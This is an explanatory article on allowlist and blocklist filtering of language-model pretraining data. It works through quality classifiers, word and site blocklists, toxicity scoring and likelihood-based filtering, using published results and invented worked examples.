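# Allowlist and blocklist filtering of pretraining data and their effects on language models

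## What it means to filter by approval or by detection

Pretraining data filtering selects the text from which a language model first learns. Developers gather far more text than they use, most of it from the public web, and use programs to select what to keep. An allowlist filter drops a document unless it meets a criterion for approval, such as coming from a chosen source or resembling text that the developers picked out as good. A blocklist filter keeps a document unless a detector flags it, perhaps because it contains a word from a banned list. Many developers apply both kinds to the same text, one after the other.

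Published allowlist filters mostly test for quality, while published blocklist filters mostly test for harm. A typical allowlist filter therefore differs from a typical blocklist filter in both its default and the trait it tests for, which makes it hard to tell which difference caused the result when the two are compared.

### Pretraining and what follows it

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the numerical strengths of its internal connections) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

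Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If the model gives the true next token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 1 bit. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of 2 bits, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. Developers usually average the loss over text they kept out of training. Many also divide by the length of the text in bytes to compare models that split text into tokens differently.

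Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text in almost any style but has not been trained as an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the next stage, post-training, as refining the base model for a particular use. Post-training includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers rely on post-training to make a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Filtering acts earlier, by changing what the base model learns during pretraining.

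### Why developers do not use the raw web

Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that gives its crawls away, has 2.16 billion pages in its October 2026 archive alone. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), a paper on building an open corpus of three trillion tokens, put Common Crawl's whole collection since 2007 at more than 250 billion pages.

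Much of this is not prose. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) lists navigation text, advertisements and duplicated material among the reasons raw crawl pages are unsuitable for training. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, describes deleting lines with phrases such as "items in cart" and "read more...". The makers of the Pile, an early open corpus, found strings of repeated characters among its most common sequences, including a row of dashes that appeared 11 million times.

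The cuts are correspondingly large. Soldaini and colleagues' first step only selected English pages and removed repeated paragraphs, yet it reduced 175.1 terabytes to 27.7. The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, follows one collection of English web pages, initially 100.8 trillion tokens, through each stage of filtering. Removing near-duplicates left 47.0 trillion tokens, hand-written rules reduced that to 14.9 trillion, and a trained classifier reduced it to 6.7 trillion, about one-fifteenth of the original.

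Developers filter partly because every token takes computing power to train on. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, with a large enough model and enough training steps, training on an unfiltered crawl gives lower loss than training on filtered versions of it, so the case for quality filtering rests partly on compute being scarce. Other reasons for filtering would remain even with unlimited compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions harmful content, dangerous knowledge, and violations of privacy and copyright among the things curators try to reduce.

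### Scores, thresholds and errors

Some filters are literal lists of sites or words. Many others use a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. The classifier gives each document a score, typically between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. A person chooses the threshold; it is not set by training. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the threshold is 0.8, so an item that scores 0.9 counts as a positive and one that scores 0.7 counts as a negative.

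The choice trades one kind of error for another. For a blocklist filter, a false positive is an acceptable document wrongly removed, and a false negative is an unwanted document wrongly kept. Lowering the threshold for removal produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. The same trade-off applies to word lists. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of keeping knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of models, compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms. On the broader of the study's two test sets, the list caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

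In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) split every method of this sort into a utility function, which scores each document, and a selection mechanism, which uses the score to decide whether to include the document. Selection can be random, so that a document with a score of 0.3 has a 30% chance of staying. This saves some of the unusual text that a fixed cut-off would lose entirely. Filters can also remove parts of documents. Soldaini and colleagues removed individual toxic sentences from web pages and kept the rest.

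### Two defaults, and how they blur

An allowlist filter drops documents the curator knows nothing about, while a blocklist filter keeps them. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between "positively-defined" filters, which identify a category of text to keep and remove everything else, and "negatively-defined" filters, which identify a category to remove and keep the rest on the assumption that it is usable.

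Filtering by approval and filtering by detection differ clearly when the filters are literal lists. A list of approved sites excludes a beekeepers' forum that isn't on it, while a list of banned words lets the forum through if it contains none of them. Apart from the check for banned words, neither result depends on what the beekeepers wrote.

Allowlists and blocklists are harder to distinguish when a classifier does the filtering. Suppose a classifier gives each document *x* an approval score *s(x)* between 0 and 1, and the filter keeps *x* whenever *s(x)* ≥ 0.7. This sounds like an allowlist. If we define a disapproval score *d(x)* = 1 − *s(x)* and drop *x* whenever *d(x)* > 0.3, the rule sounds like a blocklist. Both rules keep exactly the same documents, so no experiment could tell them apart.

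For example, the "positively-defined" quality filter that Longpre and colleagues tested scores text from 0 (high quality) to 1 (low quality) and removes whatever scores above a threshold, as one would expect of a blocklist. The name also doesn't determine how strict a filter is. On C4, a cleaned snapshot of the web from 2019, the quality filter kept 91%, 84%, 73% or 46% of the data depending on the threshold, and the "negatively-defined" toxicity filter kept between 61% and 98%. A mild quality filter can therefore keep much more of the data than a severe toxicity filter.

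The remaining difference lies partly in the threshold and partly in what the classifier learned from. A quality classifier scores how much a document resembles a reference set, a small collection of text that someone judged good. A toxicity classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and scores how likely readers are to find a text insulting, obscene, threatening or hateful. The labels matter a great deal even among classifiers for the same trait. Reflection tested two widely used public quality classifiers on a small set of deliberately tricky pages that its staff had sorted into good and bad by its own idea of quality. One classifier ranked a good page above a bad one about 65% of the time and the other 52%, where chance would give 50%. Longpre and colleagues note that "toxic" and "quality" in their results refer only to a particular classifier's output, which may differ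 from a human reader's judgment.

The remaining difference is in how the filters handle text unlike anything in the classifier's training examples. A classifier still scores such text, though nobody chose the score. A quality classifier that has learned to pick out text resembling encyclopedia articles will tend to score it low, so the filter will drop it, as an allowlist would. A toxicity classifier will tend to score the same text as harmless because it has none of the cues the classifier learned, so the filter will keep it, as a blocklist would. These are only tendencies, and a new kind of harmful document in polished prose could easily score well on quality.

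Longpre and colleagues found that some harmless text, such as biomedical papers, code and academic writing, scored low on their quality measure, and warned that over-specific filters that define what to keep may throw out useful specialist text. Hand-written rules can do the same, even though they look like a blocklist. Albalak and colleagues describe common rules that discard a page with fewer than 50 words, or one with more than one symbol such as "#" for every ten words. Each rule targets a defect, but together they in effect keep only pages that look like ordinary prose. Reflection selected mathematical, scientific and programming pages from the web by other means, and found that a standard set of these rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each group.

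### The default and the trait are separate choices

Filtering by approval and filtering by detection can each target either quality or harm. Keeping only pages that resemble Wikipedia is an allowlist filter for quality, and dropping pages in which a repeated line makes up more than 30% of the text is a blocklist filter for quality. Banned-word lists are blocklist filters for harm. An allowlist filter for harm would admit only documents that had passed a safety check, which would probably be expensive because a person or an automated system would have to check every document.

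Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than documents with low ones, partly because books contain well-edited sentences as well as swearing and sex. A quality filter may therefore keep much of the text that a toxicity filter would remove. If a model trained on quality-filtered text then produces more profanity than one trained on toxicity-filtered text, the default rule, which determines what happens to documents the filter cannot place, may have played no part. A clean test would change only the default rule and hold fixed both the trait being filtered and the retention (the share of the original corpus left after filtering).

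### An invented example

In this invented example, a corpus holds 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are harmful. A blocklist filter removes 90% of the harmful documents and 2% of the benign ones. An allowlist filter keeps 12% of the benign documents and 1% of the harmful ones.

| | Blocklist filter | Allowlist filter |
|---|---|---|
| Benign documents kept | 970,200 | 118,800 |
| Harmful documents kept | 1,000 | 100 |
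| Total kept | 971,200 | 118,900 |
| Harmful share of what is kept | 0.10% | 0.08% |

The allowlist filter lets through a tenth as many harmful documents as the blocklist filter, but harmful documents make up nearly the same share of what each filter keeps. The blocklist filter also keeps about eight times as much benign text. Its error rate is small, but 19,800 of the 28,800 documents it removes are benign, because benign documents are so much more common in the unfiltered data.

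Which figure matters depends on how the developer trains. Developers often run through a corpus more than once; Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion unique ones. A developer would need about eight passes through the allowlist-filtered corpus to train for as long as a single pass through the blocklist-filtered one. The model would then train on a harmful document roughly 820 times, compared with 1,000 times for the blocklist-filtered corpus, but it would be repeating the same hundred documents. The share is probably the better guide if the worry is a habit of speech such as insulting people, while the count of distinct documents may matter more if the worry is a body of facts scattered across many documents.

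A filter can also leave few harmful documents just because it removes a lot of text. Deleting documents at random until 12% remained would cut the number of harmful ones by 88%, to about 1,200, but their share of the data would stay at 1%.

Suppose the corpus also contains 1,000 documents of a harm that neither filter was built for, and that they pass at the same rates as benign text. The blocklist filter keeps 980 of them and the allowlist filter keeps 120. Counting both kinds of harm, the blocklist filter now keeps 1,980 harmful documents (0.20% of everything it keeps) and the allowlist filter keeps 220 (0.18%). The new harm makes up about 0.10% of each filtered corpus, the same as before filtering, and the allowlist filter keeps less of it only because it keeps less of everything. The assumed rates may be wrong for the allowlist filter, since a new harm might look unlike approved text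 and pass less often than benign documents do. It could also pass more often, as the link between toxicity and quality scores in Longpre and colleagues' data suggests.

Researchers cannot predict from this kind of arithmetic how a trained model will behave, so they pretrain models on differently filtered text and measure four things: how broad each model's capabilities are, how well it handles unfamiliar kinds of text, how well it recognises toxic text and avoids writing it, and how well it understands dangerous technical subjects. Some researchers measure these again after post-training, which can shrink or widen the gaps between base models.

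## How allowlist filters choose text

Allowlist filters differ in how much someone must know about a document before it is admitted. The strictest admit everything from sources that a person has picked. Looser filters treat readers' votes or a licence as approval, and the loosest admit any page that a classifier scores as similar enough to approved text. Looser filters supply far more text, and large-scale filtering now relies mainly on classifiers.

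### Approval by source, vote or licence

Hand-picked sources are small compared with web crawls. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) added two collections of books and English Wikipedia to their web text. Wikipedia had 3 billion tokens, while the filtered web crawl had 410 billion. They compensated by repeating Wikipedia, so GPT-3 went through it 3.4 times during training but through less than half of the crawl.

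A filter can use readers' votes to choose pages that no curator has looked at. OpenAI built WebText, a corpus of pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, for GPT-2, the model announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). According to *WebText Background*, from the OpenWebText2 project to recreate the corpus, OpenAI collected the links in all Reddit submissions up to December 2017 that had a score of at least 3, and downloaded the pages. It then removed repeated addresses and other duplicates, Wikipedia pages (which it already had) and text that wasn't in English, which left about 40 gigabytes. This method excluded any page that nobody had posted on Reddit, however good it was. A score of 3 also shows only that a few people liked a link, perhaps because it was funny.

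Links between websites are another, less successful human signal. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) kept the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank, a measure of how likely other pages are to link to a page. A model with 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable weights) scored 26.1 on the paper's main set of benchmarks after training on those pages, compared with 27.5 when trained without the PageRank filter.

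A licence filter keeps a document only if its copyright has expired or its terms allow reuse, as a Creative Commons licence does. It rejects pages with no stated licence, because copyright applies to most writing by default. The filter doesn't check quality, so it keeps a garbled scan of a Victorian sermon but rejects a clear, accurate news article if the publisher reserves its rights. Developers who also want to select for quality need a second filter.

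### GPT-3's random cutoff

Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, too much to approve by hand. They trained a logistic regression classifier to tell approved text (WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from the web) from unfiltered crawl pages. The classifier adds up weighted evidence from the words in a document and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Because Reddit users' votes helped determine which pages entered WebText, those votes also influenced the selection of crawl pages that the users had never seen.

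The filter did not use a fixed threshold. For each page, a program drew a random number *X* from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are large, and kept the page if

*X* > 1 − score.

Brown and colleagues set α, which controls how quickly large values of *X* become rare, to 9. With the software function they used, the chance that *X* exceeds a value *x* is (1 + *x*)<sup>−α</sup>. A page with score *s* survives if *X* exceeds 1 − *s*, which has probability (2 − *s*)<sup>−9</sup>. This is 100% for a score of 1, 42% for 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5 and 1 in 512 for zero. After filtering, about 570 gigabytes remained, 1.3% of the original.

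*The Pile* (2021), the paper on the open corpus of that name, describes the same rule with α set to 3, which kept 24% of the crawl pages. An α of 9 would have kept 6%.

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested this rule at different levels of strictness. Gao made six training sets with α between 1 and 8, discarding from 41% to 93% of the pages. Each set was 40 gigabytes, so stricter filters needed more raw text. Gao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set and tested it on 13 tasks. Average accuracy rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter.

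Gao's explanation was Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise hard for it. The classifier had learned to recognise text like OpenWebText2, the recreation of WebText. If it had learned to recognise good text in general, a stricter filter should have increased the share of pages resembling books. That share stayed roughly flat until the filter was discarding about 60% of pages, then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts declined even earlier. The result comes from one simple classifier, and several of the tasks showed no clear trend, but it gives a reason to doubt that resemblance to a reference set is the same as quality.

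Some later filters replaced the random draw with a fixed rule. A table of earlier filters in *AboutMe* (2024) lists GPT-3, the Pile and the open corpus RedPajama as sampling pages by score, while the filter for Meta's model LLaMA accepted or rejected each page using a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites. DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, two public datasets from 2024, were also filtered with fixed cutoffs.

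### The quality classifier, step by step

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out the usual procedure and then examined why it works. (Earlier citations give the paper's former title, *The Data-Quality Illusion*.) The steps are:

1. Choose a reference set. This might be an encyclopedia, a collection of textbook-like pages, or questions with good answers.
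2. Embed the documents. A small model turns each document into a list of numbers, 384 of them in this study, so that similar documents get similar lists.
3. Train a binary classifier on equal numbers of documents from the reference set and from the crawl. It learns to tell which of the two a document came from.
4. Score the crawl. The score is the classifier's estimate that a document came from the reference set.
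5. Keep the top fraction *k*. Scoring a sample of the crawl shows which score marks off the top 10%, say, and the filter drops every document below it.

The classifier is trained with a random sample of the crawl as its examples of bad text, and nobody labels those pages as bad. Some of them are good, and the classifier learns to give them low scores along with the rest. The choice of *k* also limits how much text is left. Nait Saada and colleagues filtered RedPajama-V2, a crawl of 32 trillion tokens, so keeping 1% of it would leave around 320 billion.

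### Two recipes: DCLM and FineWeb-Edu

DataComp-LM, or DCLM, is a testbed in which researchers filter the same pool of web text, 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, and then train models on the results with identical settings. To build their own entry, DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues applied hand-written rules, removed duplicates, and then scored the remaining text with fastText, a small, fast classifier, which they ran on words and pairs of adjacent words.

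The filter for DCLM-Baseline used a classifier trained on about 400,000 documents. Half were a sample of RefinedWeb, web text that hand-written rules had already cleaned. The other half, the approved examples, came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of largely machine-written instructions and answers for training assistants, and from high-scoring posts on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. The filter kept the top 10% of documents. DCLM-Baseline ended up with 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1.6% of the pool.

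Li and colleagues tested how much the reference set mattered by replacing it with more traditional ones and training a model of about 7 billion parameters on each filtered dataset. Their main score is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

| Reference set | Share kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and "Explain Like I'm Five" | 10% | 41.0 |
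| Mixture approximating GPT-3's | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and "Explain Like I'm Five" | 15% | 39.8 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and "Explain Like I'm Five" | 20% | 38.7 |

Changing the reference set moved the score by up to 6.3 points, while doubling the share of text kept lowered it by 2.3 points. The smaller differences may be partly noise, since Li and colleagues could not explore how much results vary between training runs. On a broader average of 53 tasks, keeping 15% did about as well as keeping 10%.

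A more elaborate classifier did not help in Li and colleagues' comparison at 1.4 billion parameters. Models trained on text filtered with fastText scored 30.2, compared with 27.2 for a classifier that used a larger model's embeddings and 27.5 for no quality classifier. They also found that human quality judgments were of limited use in identifying good training data.

DataComp-LM also tested hand-picked sources by replacing a third of the training data with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and questions from Stack Exchange. This raised the score of a model trained on C4 from 23.7 to 25.9, and gave smaller gains with two other lightly filtered crawls. With an early version of DCLM-Baseline, it lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.5. Adding approved sources after a good classifier has filtered the crawl can therefore lower the average score, at least on these tasks, which include little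 code or mathematics.

The filter for FineWeb-Edu is based on grades instead of a ready-made reference set. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, asked Meta's model Llama 3 70B to rate 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. A page earned its first point for containing some basic information relevant to education, even among advertisements, its third for being coherent and introducing concepts from school curricula, and its fifth for being perfectly suited to teaching children. The researchers asked for school-level material because the model otherwise tended to rate technical pages, such as abstracts of scientific papers, too highly.

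Running a 70-billion-parameter model over the whole crawl would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used 410,000 of the grades to train a model that needs far less. It predicts the grade from a document's embedding, and the other 50,000 grades were held back to check it. Running this model over the crawl still took 6,000 hours of processor time on high-end chips. The filter rounds each prediction to a whole number and keeps pages that score 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. A cutoff of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on a dataset that also starts from FineWeb.

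Penedo and colleagues then trained two models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, one from FineWeb-Edu and one from unfiltered FineWeb. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, against 33% for the other model, and 57% against 46% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Both benchmarks test what the filter selects for. The filter increased the share of pages about education and history, and reduced the share about business, entertainment and travel.

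The classifier's scores depend partly on style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to keep the information unchanged. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across three classifiers of this type, the rewriting moved between 5% and about 7% of pages from rejection to acceptance. The rewriting may have changed more than style, so these figures only approximate the effect of style.

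They also asked people to grade 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu instructions, and the people's grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The sample consisted of pages whose scores had changed most when the pages were rewritten, so the gap may well be smaller on ordinary pages. The gap suggests that some of the error comes from the language model's grades, before anyone trains the classifier on them.

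Researchers have adapted both recipes to other languages. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applies the FineWeb-Edu procedure to German, using Llama 3.3 70B to grade 500,000 pages for coherence and information value as well as educational quality. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes separate classifiers for 20 languages and notes that existing methods either need high-quality text in each language or have not been tested on languages that have little of it. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), keeping the top 10% of Arabic pages left so little text that the researchers copied it ten times to train a 1-billion-parameter model.

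### What the score measures

Nait Saada and colleagues show that even a perfect classifier does not necessarily give its highest scores to the pages most like the reference set.

Let *p*<sub>HQ</sub>(*x*) be the probability of drawing document *x* from the reference set (HQ stands for high quality), and *p*<sub>LQ</sub>(*x*) the probability of drawing it from the crawl (LQ, low quality). If the classifier trains on equal numbers from each and is as accurate as any classifier could be, its score is

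*s*(*x*) = *p*<sub>HQ</sub>(*x*) / (*p*<sub>HQ</sub>(*x*) + *p*<sub>LQ</sub>(*x*)).

This is the probability that a document came from the reference set, given that it is *x*. Dividing the top and bottom by *p*<sub>LQ</sub>(*x*) gives *s* = *r* / (*r* + 1), where *r* = *p*<sub>HQ</sub>(*x*) / *p*<sub>LQ</sub>(*x*) is the likelihood ratio. Since *s* increases with *r*, the filter ranks documents by how much more common they are in the reference set than in the crawl.

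A and B are two invented documents. It may help to think of them as two kinds of page, since any single real document has a tiny probability.

| | Probability in reference set | Probability in crawl | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

B is two and a half times as likely as A under the reference set, but it is also ten times as common in the crawl. The score is lower for text that is common in the crawl, so A ranks higher.

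Importance sampling, by contrast, is meant to select crawl pages in the same mix as the reference set. Among 1,000 crawl pages there are about 10 of kind A and 100 of kind B. Importance sampling weights each page by its ratio, in effect using every A twice and half of the Bs once. This gives 20 As and 50 Bs, the same 2 to 5 proportion as in the reference set. A quality classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 keeps the 10 As and drops every B. Both methods use the same ratio, but the classifier uses it only to decide which pages to keep, so those pages stay in the proportions they had in the crawl.

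The formula also implies that the sample used as bad text matters as much as the reference set. Suppose hand-written rules had removed four-fifths of the B pages before the classifier was trained. B's share of the crawl would fall to about 0.022 and its ratio would rise to 2.3. A's share of the smaller crawl would rise slightly, so its ratio would fall to about 1.8 and B would now rank first. Brown and colleagues used raw crawl pages as the bad text, while Li and colleagues used text that rules had already cleaned, so their classifiers would score pages differently even with the same reference set.

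Classifiers can pick up differences that have nothing to do with quality. One of the reference sets in the study, OpenOrca, consists of machine-written answers to instructions and has shorter documents than the crawl, so the classifier learned to score short documents highly. Restricting the lengths of the OpenOrca examples did not remove this preference, which disappeared only when the researchers matched the lengths of the crawl examples.

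### Tests with different reference sets

Nait Saada and colleagues filtered RedPajama-V2 using several reference sets and a range of values for *k*, then trained a 350-million-parameter model on each result. They kept every filtered set large enough to train on without repetition, so that a shortage of text could not affect the comparison. They measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of a school science test, and its loss on the reference set used to filter its training data.

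Accuracy generally rose as *k* shrank. This held for OpenOrca, KnowledgePile (a collection of knowledge-heavy web pages), the DCLM pair of OpenHermes and "Explain Like I'm Five", and the ARC-Easy questions used as their own reference set. With OpenWebMath, a set of mathematical web pages, accuracy dipped at the smallest *k*, probably because the selected text had become too specialised.

As the filter became stricter, loss on the reference set fell steadily only for ARC-Easy. For the other reference sets, it fell at first and then rose. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. This suggests that stricter filtering did not consistently bring the training data closer to the reference set.

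The link between loss and closeness comes from a standard identity. For a model that has captured its training data perfectly, the average loss on the reference set equals

*H*(*D*<sub>HQ</sub>) + KL(*D*<sub>HQ</sub> ‖ *D*<sub>filtered</sub>).

The first term is the unpredictability of the reference text, which no filter changes. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the filtered data is from the reference set, and is zero when the two match. So if the loss rises, the filtered data is moving away from the reference set. The loss measures this distance only roughly, because a 350-million-parameter model captures its training data far from perfectly. Still, every model in the comparison was the same size, and the filter was supposed to lower the loss.

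Nait Saada and colleagues propose that the U-shape arises because the classifier also sorts the reference set. Some documents in KnowledgePile look much like ordinary web pages, and the classifier gives them low scores. The researchers divided KnowledgePile into ten equal groups by score. As *k* shrank, loss on the highest-scoring group fell steadily, while loss on the lowest-scoring group rose sharply. Averaging the ten groups produces the U-shape. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the highest-scoring group improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, while fine-tuning on KnowledgePile as a whole did not.

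They next compared the classifier with an importance-sampling method. As the theory predicts, importance sampling gave lower loss on the reference set. It also gave better accuracy on ARC-Easy when ARC-Easy was the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference set, the classifier gave better accuracy. Matching the reference set closely therefore works better when the set represents exactly what the developer wants the model to be good at, which is seldom true of a general-purpose model.

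Filtering with a reference set can produce better training data than the reference set itself, even when the set is large enough to train on without repetition. This is surprising because developers usually assume they would train on the reference set directly if it were big enough. The researchers used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the crawl and treated that selection as a new, large reference set. A model trained directly on this set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a new classifier with the set as its reference and kept only the top 1% of the text it ranked. A model trained on that text reached 53.8%.

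This evidence is limited because the large "reference set" was itself filtered web text. The experiment in effect compares a loose selection from the crawl with a much stricter one, and the earlier tests had already found that stricter selections score better. The result gives some reason to doubt that more text of the approved kind is always best, but it doesn't show whether filtered web pages would beat an equally large supply of text as good as OpenOrca.

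### Removing the bad or imitating the good

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality classifiers work more by removing bad text than by finding text that resembles the good examples. The rising loss on the reference sets supports the view that resemblance matters less, since a filter that mainly selected text like OpenOrca would not have made models worse at predicting OpenOrca.

The first half is less certain. If filtering helped only by removing junk, accuracy should level off once the junk was gone, but it often kept rising at very strict cutoffs. Part of the gain may come from selecting text that happens to suit the benchmark. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and describe the method as a way to align training data with the tests developers use. No reference set was best on every benchmark. The scores also failed a test the researchers propose for genuine quality, which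 is whether training on cleaner text helps a model predict dirtier text.

By this analysis, "allowlist" describes these filters only loosely. A literal allowlist would ignore how common a page is in the crawl, since a page is either on the list or not. A quality classifier scores a kind of page lower the more common it is in the crawl, so it also acts partly like a blocklist. Consider a third kind of page, C, with probability 0.0002 in the reference set and 0.00005 in the crawl. C is a hundred times rarer than A in the reference set, but its ratio is 4, so an ideal classifier would rank it first despite its rarity. An ideal classifier would give a score of zero to a kind of page that never appears in the reference set, as one would expect of an allowlist, though a real classifier's score for such pages is only a guess.

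FineWeb-Edu uses a fixed cutoff, so a page with a grade of 3 is kept regardless of what else is in the crawl. When a filter keeps the top 10% of pages, whether a page passes depends on how the other pages score. If spam pages doubled the size of the crawl and all scored near the bottom, the filter would keep twice as many pages as before, and the additional ones would be ordinary pages that had previously missed the cut.

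## How blocklist filters find text to remove

Blocklist filters use detectors that range from a list of banned web addresses, which a program can check without reading the page, to a language model that reads part of every document. Unlike a word list, the detectors that need more computation can take context into account. Developers also combine detectors, using one that needs little computation to choose which documents to pass to one that needs more.

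### Blocked web addresses

The filters that need the least computation compare a page's address with a list of unwanted sites, often one made for another purpose. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), the paper on the OSCAR 22.01 corpus, uses the UT1 lists, which schools normally use to control internet access. The adult list has about 3.7 million entries, contributed by people and automated programs. The lists also include some social networks and other sites where only part of the content is adult, so blocking them can also remove harmless pages.

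A developer can extend a list of blocked sites by checking what each site publishes. In *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024), the researchers blocked any site on the UT1 lists, and any site where too many pages contained banned expressions or the names of dating sites. They set the thresholds by hand to catch as much harmful text as possible, and acknowledge that this blocked many harmless sites. They also blocked Wikipedia, but only because they planned to add its text from another source.

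### Word lists

A word list can be used to filter pages individually, wherever they come from. The best-known example is the filter for C4, the web corpus introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). It removes any page containing even one entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete, where a false positive does little harm because the engine can offer another suggestion.

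Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt C4 with and without this step in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). The word list removed 30 million of 395 million pages (about 8%), but those pages held 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed, as expected when a single match is enough to remove a page, since a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

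Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 pages removed by the list into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Some pages in those clusters may still have been hateful, because the clusters reflect a page's topic, not whether it is offensive. The list also disproportionately removed text by and about some minority groups.

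Word lists also miss text they are meant to remove, because people can express contempt or make a lewd suggestion without using any listed word. Dodge and colleagues mention innuendo as an example and recommend against using word lists to build web corpora.

Albalak and colleagues report that developers nevertheless reused the C4 list for mC4, a multilingual version of C4. They also describe a milder rule, used for the multilingual corpus ROOTS, which is based on the ratio of flagged words to all words, so one swear word in a long article has little effect.

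Developers sometimes knowingly accept false positives. The Dutch word list in *Fietje* (2024), a paper on a small Dutch model, includes "zak", which is an insult but also the ordinary word for a bag. Fietje's training continued from an existing model, so a strict list was less of a problem than it would have been for a model trained from scratch. The paper proposes refining the list later and adding other measures, such as automatic classification.

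### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier scores a passage as a whole, so in principle it can distinguish an insult from a discussion of insults. The most widely used has been Perspective API, an online service that Jigsaw, a Google incubator, built to help websites moderate comments. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's engineering lead said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

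Perspective gives text a score between 0 and 1, which users can read as the probability that the text is toxic. At a threshold of 0.5, a filter removes text that is more likely toxic than not. Longpre and colleagues used Perspective scores to filter toxic text from C4, and the share of text they kept varied widely with the threshold.

The definition suits comments better than documents. A racist pamphlet in measured prose might drive few people out of a discussion, and a war novel full of swearing might score high. Relying on an outside service has also caused problems, because Jigsaw has retrained the model without notice, so the same text could receive a different score later. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will shut down after 31 December 2026, with no direct help for users moving to another tool. A threshold chosen for Perspective may not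 have the same effect with another classifier.

### Filtering by a language model's likelihoods

Toxicity classifiers need labelled examples, and each is tied to its makers' definition of toxicity. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) avoided both problems by using an ordinary language model as the detector. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 366 gigabytes of web text, then wrote several "trigger phrases", short statements of the racist, jingoistic or hateful views they wanted to remove.

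For each document *d* and trigger phrase *t*, they appended the phrase to an excerpt from the start of the document and computed how likely the model thought that continuation was:

log *p*(*t* | *d*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*(*t<sub>i</sub>* | *d*, *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>*i*−1</sub>).

Here *t<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*th token of the phrase. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so a score closer to zero means a more likely continuation. A racist slogan is more likely to follow a racist pamphlet than a recipe, so the pamphlet scores higher. After applying a word list, the researchers removed every document whose highest score across the phrases exceeded −4.0. The dataset shrank by 3.7%.

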